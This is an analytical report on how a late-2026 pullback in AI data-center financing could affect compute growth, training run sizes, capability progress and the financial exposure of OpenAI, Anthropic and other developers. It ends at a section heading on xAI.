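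The Michigan project also got its money in April, when lenders were far more willing to fund data centers than they are now. A similar project that lost its main backer in December 2026 might not find a replacement, especially if Oracle were the tenant.

### Later phases and other Stargate sites

An expansion is easier to cancel than the first phase of a campus because almost all of the money for it is still unspent. Oracle and OpenAI had talked with Crusoe since mid-2025 about expanding their campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. They dropped the plan in March 2026 after difficult negotiations over financing and changes in OpenAI's forecasts of its needs, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. Work on the first 1.2 GW continued.

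Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it look for another tenant. Microsoft soon agreed to lease about 700 MW next to the existing campus (The Decoder, *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*). By late March Crusoe was clearing land for the new site, which will have its own 900 MW power plant, and construction of a 450 MW building started in October (Crusoe, 2026). OpenAI lost the capacity, but Crusoe kept building for a tenant with much stronger finances.

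Microsoft turned down a later phase of a Texas project when it decided not to use an option to more than double its agreement with Nscale there, according to Kalia (2026), in *Microsoft will not expand Texas data center deal with UK's Nscale*. The decision did not affect Microsoft's existing contract at the site. Money doesn't seem to have been the reason. Nayar, in *Microsoft Reportedly Steps Back From Renewing Data Center Contract With Nvidia-Backed Nscale*, cites a Bloomberg report that the site was still waiting for approval of its power connection.

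At Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW Stargate campus in New Mexico, a power problem turned into a financial one. The state twice refused the route of a gas pipeline, which pushed its completion back to February 2027, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). In September, Oracle sent the developer, a unit of Blue Owl, a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside the companies' control may prevent them from meeting the contract.

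If both sides agree that a force majeure event has occurred, Oracle could defer its rent for three years, but it would still owe the full lease term later. Oracle is not trying to leave the project. The Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that about 20 banks had provided an $18 billion construction loan and that debt tied to the project was trading below 90 cents on the dollar. The notice does not put the loan in default.

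SB Energy's projects look more vulnerable. The company has never completed a data center and needs $174 billion to meet its commitments, largely to OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times. With so much left to spend, a moderate fall in the value of those contracts could make some of its projects not worth finishing.

### When the lost capacity would have arrived

Epoch AI has estimated lead times for computing investments of different sizes, and each tenfold increase in size adds roughly a year. The last column of the table applies these estimates to a project that a developer abandons in December 2026 before starting work.

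| Investment | What takes the time | Lead time | Computing would have arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero | Almost at once |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months | Mid-2027 |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
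| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years | Late 2028 |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years | Late 2030 to late 2031 |

A gigawatt campus now costs more than $30 billion, but two to three years is probably still about right for construction, because developers build large campuses in phases and can open the first buildings early. Construction times vary widely, from the 122 days xAI took to build its first Colossus data center to the four to five years Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus to take.

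A campus that already has its permits, power and tenant needs less time. If a lender's refusal stopped such a project just before construction, its computing would have come online between December 2027 and June 2028, based on Sightline's typical building time. Crusoe's new site in Abilene is on a similar schedule, with about 15 months between land clearing and the first power.

A pullback that began in October 2026 should therefore reduce capacity only slightly in 2027 and much more in 2028 and 2029. Chips are the main exception. If a neocloud can't finance the computers for a building that is nearly ready, the shortfall could appear by mid-2027, and satellite counts of construction starts would not show it.

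## How less new capacity leads to smaller training runs

If construction slows, developers still have all the chips they already use. The size of their largest training runs then depends on how fast the world's supply of chips keeps growing and how much of that supply they are willing to devote to one model.

### How spending changes the compute stock

The compute stock is all the AI chips in operation, counted in H100-equivalents. Each year it changes like this:

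next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + spending × computing power per dollar

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while hyperscalers' capex grew by about 70%. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. A simple example can show the effect of a pullback. It starts with a stock that grew by 67 last year, from 33 to 100, and assumes that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year and that nobody retires any chips.

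If spending stays flat, next year's purchases add 67 × 1.3, or 87. If spending halves, they add 44, and if it grows 70%, they add 148. The table continues the calculation for three years.

| Spending | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows 70% a year | 100 | 248 | 575 | 1,298 |
| Stays flat | 100 | 187 | 300 | 448 |
| Halves once, then stays flat | 100 | 144 | 200 | 274 |

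Even when spending halves, the stock of chips nearly triples in three years because the new chips add to the old ones. If spending stopped, the stock would stay at its starting level of 100. It would shrink only if owners retired chips faster than they bought them, which is unlikely soon because two-thirds of the stock is less than a year old. With spending halved, the stock would still reach 241 if owners scrapped the older third within three years.

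A pullback slows the growth of the stock immediately, long before it shrinks the stock. When spending grows 70% a year, the stock grows by a factor of 2.3 to 2.5 each year. With flat spending, it grows by a factor of 1.9 in the first year and 1.5 in the third.

The assumption of 30% more computing power per dollar each year may be too low. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites a newer Epoch AI estimate of 49% a year since 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to global AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. That is almost exactly the growth that 70% more spending and 49% more computing power per dollar would produce each year. At 49%, the stock of computing capacity would reach about 570 after three years of flat spending and 335 if spending halved.

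A long slump could change that rate in either direction. Chipmakers might cut prices to keep customers, so each dollar would buy more. But they might also spend less on designing the next generation of chips.

The table counts chips when they start working, well after companies decide to buy them. The writer Benjamin Todd points out that new advances might attract more investment before a capex cut takes effect.

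### From the stock to a single run

The size of one training run depends on how much of the stock the developer can use and what it does with it:

run size = stock × developer's share × share given to that run × duration × fraction of peak speed

In this formula, the stock is the combined peak speed of all the chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. Real training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

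OpenAI is a good example because it has published its total data center power. Epoch AI converts that figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 11% of the roughly 16 million then operating worldwide. Suppose OpenAI gave 10% of its chips to one run for 100 days, and they reached 30% of their peak speed. The run would take

170,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.3 ≈ 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP

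which is about 22 times the size of GPT-4. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a developer can make up for a loss in one with a gain in another. If OpenAI had 30% fewer chips than it planned, it could still do the same run by giving it 14.3% of its chips instead of 10%.

Developers rarely say how large their training runs are, but Anthropic recently said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. backslashN (2026) notes in a December 5 forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this limit covers both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the later training stages.

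That is surprisingly little, only five times the size of GPT-4's training run. A million H100s running at 30% of their peak could do it in less than four days, and Anthropic probably had at least that many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's largest models may have used more. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov, who has published estimates of model sizes, writes that the statement doesn't rule out larger Mythos and Fable models. He guesses about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first version of Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10^27 for its successor. Nesov is an outsider, and he lowered some of his earlier estimates after Anthropic's disclosure.

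A run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 580,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. Epoch AI cites forecasts that Anthropic will have 5 to 6 GW of capacity by the end of 2026. If that capacity held as many chips per gigawatt as OpenAI's did a year earlier, 5 GW would be about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The run would then need 13% of them.

Anthropic has voluntarily delayed a pretraining run until January 2027, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down for safety reasons. Nesov thinks this run will train the successor to Fable. So a large run can be delayed even when the developer has the money and chips for it.

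OpenAI also chose a smaller training run than it could have. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, according to Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed about half of them for three months to train a model with 10^27 FLOP. He called using that many for one run "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed the chips for customers and experiments.

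Developers therefore seem able to make their biggest runs much larger without new chips, if they are willing to give up other uses of the chips they have.

### How developers divide their chips

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D), according to Epoch AI, and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models). Most of the R&D money went to experiments, preparatory runs and models that OpenAI never released, rather than to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax, which spent $141 million on R&D computing, and Z.ai, which spent $216 million.

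These figures measure spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs.

Anthropic's division of computing spending in the first half of 2026 looks similar to OpenAI's in 2024. Serving customers took 27% of Anthropic's computing bill, while inference took 26% of OpenAI's combined spending on R&D and inference. Other estimates of inference's share are much higher. Transformer cites an estimate of 44% for OpenAI, and Heffernan reports that inference will take about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, a figure that includes many companies that run models but never train large ones.

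Some inference also counts as research. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The chips running those agents are used for internal work rather than for serving customers or training a model.

Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference. Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data center team, said that OpenAI used to stop training a model at a certain point, but that its models are now essentially always in training (Muppidi, in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*). A developer that keeps training the same model for a year can use a very large total number of FLOP without ever using many chips at once.

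### What a developer can shift to protect its largest run

Suppose a developer wants its largest run to keep growing fourfold a year, as frontier runs did until 2024. Its share of the world's chips and the duration of its runs stay constant, and its largest run now uses 10% of its chips. The table shows what percentage that run would need on each spending path.

| Spending | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
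| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows 70% a year | 16% | 28% | 49% |
| Stays flat | 21% | 53% | 143% |
| Halves once, then stays flat | 28% | 80% | 234% |

A training run can't use more than 100% of a developer's chips, so the developer could keep up the old pace for about two years after spending stopped growing, though by then the run would take half of its chips. This agrees with an earlier estimate by Epoch AI that developers could keep scaling their training runs for another one to two years after the growth of their compute stock slowed. A developer that starts at 5% could keep up the pace for longer, since every figure in the table would be half as large.

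The table also shows that fourfold growth is hard to sustain even without a pullback. If spending keeps growing 70% a year, the run's share of the developer's chips still has to rise almost fivefold in three years.

#### Experiments

Cutting experiments is probably the easiest way to free up chips, because experiments take so much of the R&D budget and customers don't notice when they stop. But researchers use experiments to find better training methods and to check that a large run will work before they start it. A developer that stopped most of them could train a larger model this year, but it would have fewer new methods next year.

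#### Customer service

Taking chips away from customers immediately reduces revenue, which is a bad trade for a company already struggling to raise money. The developer also doesn't control all of this capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and the developer may have no way to move those chips to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

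Newer chips make this trade easier because they have improved much more at serving customers than at arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the peak speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026)). Agents work with very long texts, so memory and the connections between chips matter as much as arithmetic. If a developer's capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold and its customers' use tripled, the share of its chips needed to serve them would fall by about a third.

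The next generation of chips will probably help less. Epoch AI calculates that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can run eight times as many agents as an older H200, but that the coming Vera Rubin chip will run only 2.2 times as many as the GB300. These estimates are theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked them with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the calculated speed.

A developer that has to train a smaller model can sometimes get better answers by giving it more computing power for each question. This helps when money for a large training run is short, but it makes every answer more expensive. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concludes that developers who can freely trade computing power between training and inference (running the trained model) should use similar amounts for each.

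#### Longer runs

Training for 200 days instead of 100 doubles the size of the run without any new chips. Developers have already relied heavily on longer runs. According to Heffernan, Epoch AI attributes the growth of frontier runs since 2018 to more chips (about 1.7 times a year), longer runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times).

Longer runs can't keep providing that much growth. A run that takes 100 days now would take 338 days after three more years at that rate. The developer would wait almost a year for a model, while competitors that started later could use better methods and faster chips.

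#### Several sites

A developer that trains at one site can use only the chips there. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's Indiana campus, which may have been around half of its total. It could use more of the rest by spreading a single run across several sites.

The sites have to exchange results throughout the run, and long-distance connections are slower than those inside a building. If two equal sites each reached 30% of their peak speed alone but only 25% together, the combined run would be about 1.7 times as large as a run at one site, instead of twice as large. Anthropic also rents three types of chips, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which would be even harder to combine in a single run.

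#### A larger share of the world's chips

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The table shows approximate figures for each developer, based on these estimates and a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Chips it could use (H100-equivalents) | Share of the world's stock |
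| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | A little under 2 million | About 12% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more |
| Meta's AI lab | About 1 million | About 6% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |

The numbers for DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. The world total is also uncertain, because it depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. Epoch AI assumes that installation takes three months, but if it takes six, the equivalent of only about 12 million H100s was operating.

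OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares have probably grown since. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic has rented all of xAI's first large data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

A frontier developer can rent chips that others use now, so its compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while. In Epoch AI's example, if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

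A pullback would use up this room to grow much faster. If spending stayed flat and the two companies still quadrupled their compute each year, they would have 43% of the world's chips after one year and would need more chips than existed after two. The companies would also have to pay for the chips, and others hold much of the remaining capacity under long contracts. A slump might make some of that capacity cheap, but a developer short of money may still be unable to afford it.

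Once a developer cannot increase its share of the world's compute, its own compute can grow only as fast as the world's. If computing power per dollar rises 30% a year, quadrupling compute each year would require spending to triple annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to roughly $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow that fast only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy. It does not expect progress to stop otherwise, because developers can train new models and improve their methods with the chips they have.

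### What slower compute growth does to capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a human expert an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

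In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and on a multiplier A for better algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

If new methods let a developer get the same result with a third of the FLOP, A has tripled. A improves because developers run experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A ends up growing at λ/β times that rate. Because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, A can keep growing steadily only if E does too.

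The last step is to combine the two equations. If training and experiments grow together, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. If γ is constant, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. For example, if compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, its growth rate would be half as high on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

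#### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in training methods. They used two model families that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on two logarithmic axes should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

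The 30 data points fit that prediction well. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups compared, and 95% after adjusting for models that had too few or too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. The paper puts γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much compute with the same methods gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The evidence is limited, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. The line flattens somewhat for the largest models. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. The test also covers only training compute, so it can't show whether better algorithms depend on compute for experiments, the assumption that matters most in a pullback.

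They estimate from the same data that better algorithms multiply the value of training compute by 3.5 each year. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

#### The forecast delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its usual rate until 2028 and then slows. With that slowdown, they predict that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

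The delays are longer for harder tasks because AI reaches easy milestones before compute growth slows and hard ones afterwards. They also grow if γ falls as AI models get larger, which is possible given the flattening line. In a version of the model that includes this effect, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since then, so the dates no longer hold, but the model is still useful for comparing spending paths. Suppose a developer's compute grows exactly as fast as the world's stock of compute. After three years of flat spending, its models would be about as capable as they would have been after 1.7 years if spending had grown 70% a year, a delay of about 16 months. If spending halved once, the delay would be nearly two years. Like the rest of the model, these figures assume that only compute limits progress.

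### Whether research labor can replace compute

The model leaves out research labor, so it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and improve AI faster and faster without more chips.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, using the growth rate of OpenAI's staff, about 1.6 times a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human labor makes little difference. But AI labor can grow much faster than a company's staff. With the appendix's numbers, research labor would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to fully offset compute doubling each year instead of quadrupling.

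Some evidence against a fixed link between compute and progress predates AI doing much research. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the time horizon began doubling about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, although compute was not growing any faster. It credits reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Two years at that pace produce a time horizon about ten times longer than the old trend would. A new method can therefore substitute for a lot of additional compute, at least once.

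By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human oversees it. Anthropic says Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area it measured.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how this affects progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

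The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The simplest version of the Whitfill model does not allow for an acceleration without faster compute growth, because it ties the pace of progress to the growth of compute.

The doubling depends on how it is measured. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had before October 2025, but that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the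 conclusion properly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said the company did this partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and the company as a whole clearly did not become 12 times faster, possibly because researchers who work faster still have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

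Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a version of this argument. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips deserve some of the credit for the faster progress. Once he counts them, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. His calculation uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

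pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Under this formula, a developer with half the R&D compute it had planned makes progress at 73% of the planned pace. It could return to the planned pace with 1.8 times as much research labor. To double its pace without more chips, it would need 3.5 times as much labor.

METR's finding about training compute is consistent with Tadepalli's explanation, because experiments can use more chips even when training runs don't grow any faster. Anthropic's computing costs also fit it. They roughly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, and most of the spending in that half year went to research and training. It isn't clear how much of the increase went to experiments.

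METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. But it was studying a company whose chip supply was growing very quickly, so its report provides little evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

Anthropic's 30,000 agents also need chips for as long as they work, so a developer that replaced experiments with more agents would free up less capacity than it seems. But Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. A developer with a fixed number of chips can therefore run more agents of the same quality each year.

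Anthropic's recent models are the clearest sign that capabilities depend on much more than the size of the final training run. They can do far more than GPT-4 could in 2023, yet most of them used no more than five times its training compute. If Anthropic's runs had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's size, they would have been 64 times as large by 2026. Better methods made up for the difference, and Anthropic used a lot of compute to find and test them.

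This gives developers a reason not to put their largest run ahead of everything else. If a lender's refusal left a developer with a third fewer chips than planned, it would probably get better models over the next few years by shrinking the run and keeping its experiments than by canceling experiments to keep the run at full size. In a pullback, the size of training runs could therefore fall further behind plan than capabilities do.

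## Which AI developers are most exposed

How soon a developer has to choose between a large training run and its other work depends on its finances. Five measures help to compare developers:

- commitments relative to revenue, meaning everything the developer has agreed to pay divided by a year's revenue
- months of cash, meaning the money it holds divided by the cash it loses each month
- reliance on new money from lenders or shareholders
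- the financial health of the companies that supply its computing power
- freedom to cancel contracts or resell capacity

The table applies them to seven US companies that train models. Yearly revenue is third-quarter 2026 revenue times four, and cash is what each company held on September 30, 2026.

| Developer | Commitments ÷ yearly revenue | Cash | New outside money | Suppliers | Freedom to cancel or resell |
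| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 18 (November) | 35 months | $15 billion of a $20 billion round (early December) | Oracle and CoreWeave weak, Microsoft and Amazon strong | Terms unknown for 94% of contracts |
| Anthropic | 13 (September) | Operations bring in cash | $81 billion IPO (November) | Mostly strong, but Nscale weak | 66% of contracts non-cancelable |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.7 for its new chip lease alone (November) | Fourth-quarter capex of 2.4 to 2.7 times third-quarter revenue | $44 billion of notes (November) | Runs its own data centers | Already rents chips to rivals |
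| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | 2.1 (October) | 87 months | $41 billion of bonds and shares (third quarter) | Designs its own chips | Can rent to cloud customers |
| Meta | 3.2 (October) | 117 months | $35 billion share sale (autumn) | Runs its own data centers | No established cloud business |
| Microsoft | Mainly sells computing | Positive free cash flow | Little needed | Runs its own data centers | Can rent to cloud customers |
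| Amazon | Mainly sells computing | Negative free cash flow | Bonds | Designs some of its own chips | Can rent to cloud customers |

Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments comes from its prospectus and includes payments as late as 2045. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its total comes from suppliers' filings and company announcements. AIStockWire counts both developers' computing contracts the same way and gets $730.4 billion for OpenAI, or 18 times its revenue, and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, or 10 times its revenue.

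Even this comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because its revenue includes sales through cloud partners and OpenAI's does not. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that investors who calculated OpenAI's revenue on the same basis got about $70 billion, which would lower OpenAI's ratio to 10.

### OpenAI

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (Reuters, 2026). At the 2026 rate, the $130 billion on its balance sheet would last about 35 months. *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (Tom's Hardware France, 2026) reports cash reserves of "more than" $100 billion, and $100 billion would last about 27 months at the same rate.

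Both estimates assume very fast revenue growth, because the $40 billion burn forecast depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion in 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reports that in February OpenAI forecast 2027 revenue of about $62 billion and a cash burn of $57 billion. Revenue plus burn roughly equals planned spending, which has risen from $119 billion to $145 billion. If revenue stayed at its present $50 billion a year and OpenAI still spent $145 billion, it would burn $95 billion in 2027 and run out of money around the spring of 2028.

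OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn have also been too low. In early 2025 it expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. It raised that forecast to $17 billion later in 2025 and to $25 billion in February 2026.

OpenAI will need more outside money even if sales recover. In July, it planned to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. If it had burned about $34 billion of that by the end of September, it would need well over $100 billion on top of what it holds. It plans to go public in the first half of 2027, but investors told the Financial Times that it may have to accept less than its current $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Xataka's *OpenAI va camino de gastar 45.000 millones de dólares este año* (2026).

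The health of its suppliers varies a lot. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* compares each contract with the supplier's backlog, which is the value of everything its customers have ordered:

| Supplier | OpenAI's contracts | Share of the supplier's backlog | Supplier's finances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | $300 billion | 45% | $167 billion of debt and leases, rated one step above junk |
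| Microsoft | $250 billion | 37% | Very profitable, and owns about 27% of OpenAI |
| Amazon | $138 billion | 24% | Very profitable, and plans to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI |
| CoreWeave | $22 billion | 17% | Heavily indebted |
| Cerebras | $20 billion | About 40 times its 2025 revenue | Owes OpenAI $1 billion |

The shares are upper limits because some contracts only set maximum amounts and the suppliers have already delivered part of the computing. Slightly more than half of the contract value is with Microsoft and Amazon, which could keep building through a credit squeeze. Oracle is the main worry because it has the largest contract and much weaker finances than those two companies.

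CoreWeave matters less to OpenAI than its news coverage suggests. But it rents buildings for 15 years or more and lets them to customers for shorter periods, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*, so it could be left paying for space that nobody wants. The same article describes SoftBank as having borrowed heavily to bet its future on OpenAI. SoftBank would therefore be least able to provide more money if OpenAI ran into trouble.

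Perera (2026), in *Who Pays First*, describes Nvidia's guarantees on nine of the buildings at the Ohio campus of SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, up to a total of $105 billion. Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for service, and Nvidia doesn't expect the first to take effect before February 2028. The guarantees may reassure lenders about the finished campus, but they won't pay for its construction.

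OpenAI could probably drop much of the future capacity in its chip deals without paying for it, though how much is unclear. It has announced deals for 26 GW of chips with Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, but only AMD's 6 GW is a firm contract. The Nvidia deal is a letter of intent, and Broadcom's terms are not public.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, but it had an operating loss of $567 million after a $974 million profit in the second. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company mainly blamed the $5 billion of computing power it bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. The loss also includes a non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching employees' donations. Operations brought in about $2.6 billion of cash during the quarter,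 so there is no burn rate for calculating how many months Anthropic's cash would last.

The danger comes later, as payments on its contracts increase. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives the dates by which it must pay:

| Period | Committed payments | Per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
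| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, which would nearly cover the first year's payments but fall far short of the later ones. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and its IPO added $81 billion.

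If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing and its other costs were $23 billion a year, near the top of the range consistent with its recent accounts, it could meet its payments until about the middle of 2030. This estimate includes only the purchases it has already committed to, not the additional $125 billion to $150 billion it plans to spend on Google's chips. Anthropic clearly has more time than OpenAI, but the two dates exaggerate the difference because the estimate for OpenAI included planned spending.

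Most of Anthropic's suppliers are financially strong. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can build without Anthropic's help. Broadcom's position is more complicated because it has about $161 billion of equipment leases with Anthropic and guarantees some of the loans that pay for the chips.

In October, banks and Blackstone agreed to finance another $63 billion of equipment for Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom has to pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the price the equipment fetches, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026):

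Broadcom's payment = 0.725 × debt − sale price

If the vehicle owed $50 billion and the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion. Broadcom could lose up to about $43 billion on this deal, on top of the $29 billion it could owe under the earlier one. A rating agency analyst warned that Google's TPUs are harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them.

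None of this would let Anthropic keep the chips after a default.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for lease payments, through notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% if revenue falls short of agreed conditions. Certain defaults could make many of the leases payable at once and limit Anthropic's use of the loan, according to CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The loan is therefore least useful in a severe revenue shortfall. Ordinary bonds might also be expensive, since Blackstone expects rating agencies to grade Anthropic BB+, just below investment grade, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026).

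Some of Anthropic's newer suppliers are much weaker financially. Anthropic has agreed to pay Nscale and Lambda up to $86 billion between them. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the AI labs' largest commitment to Nscale is 3,133 times Nscale's yearly revenue, compared with 9.9 times for Oracle. Nscale has to raise nearly all the money before it can deliver, but Anthropic pays only for capacity it receives.

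Two-thirds of Anthropic's contract value is non-cancelable, but the company could save a very large amount by ending its deal with SpaceX. That deal has grown to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, as Tom's Hardware found in the prospectus. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Leaving could cut Anthropic's costs by $37 billion a year, which is more than half of its current revenue, but it would lose the computing power just as quickly.

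### xAI, inside SpaceX

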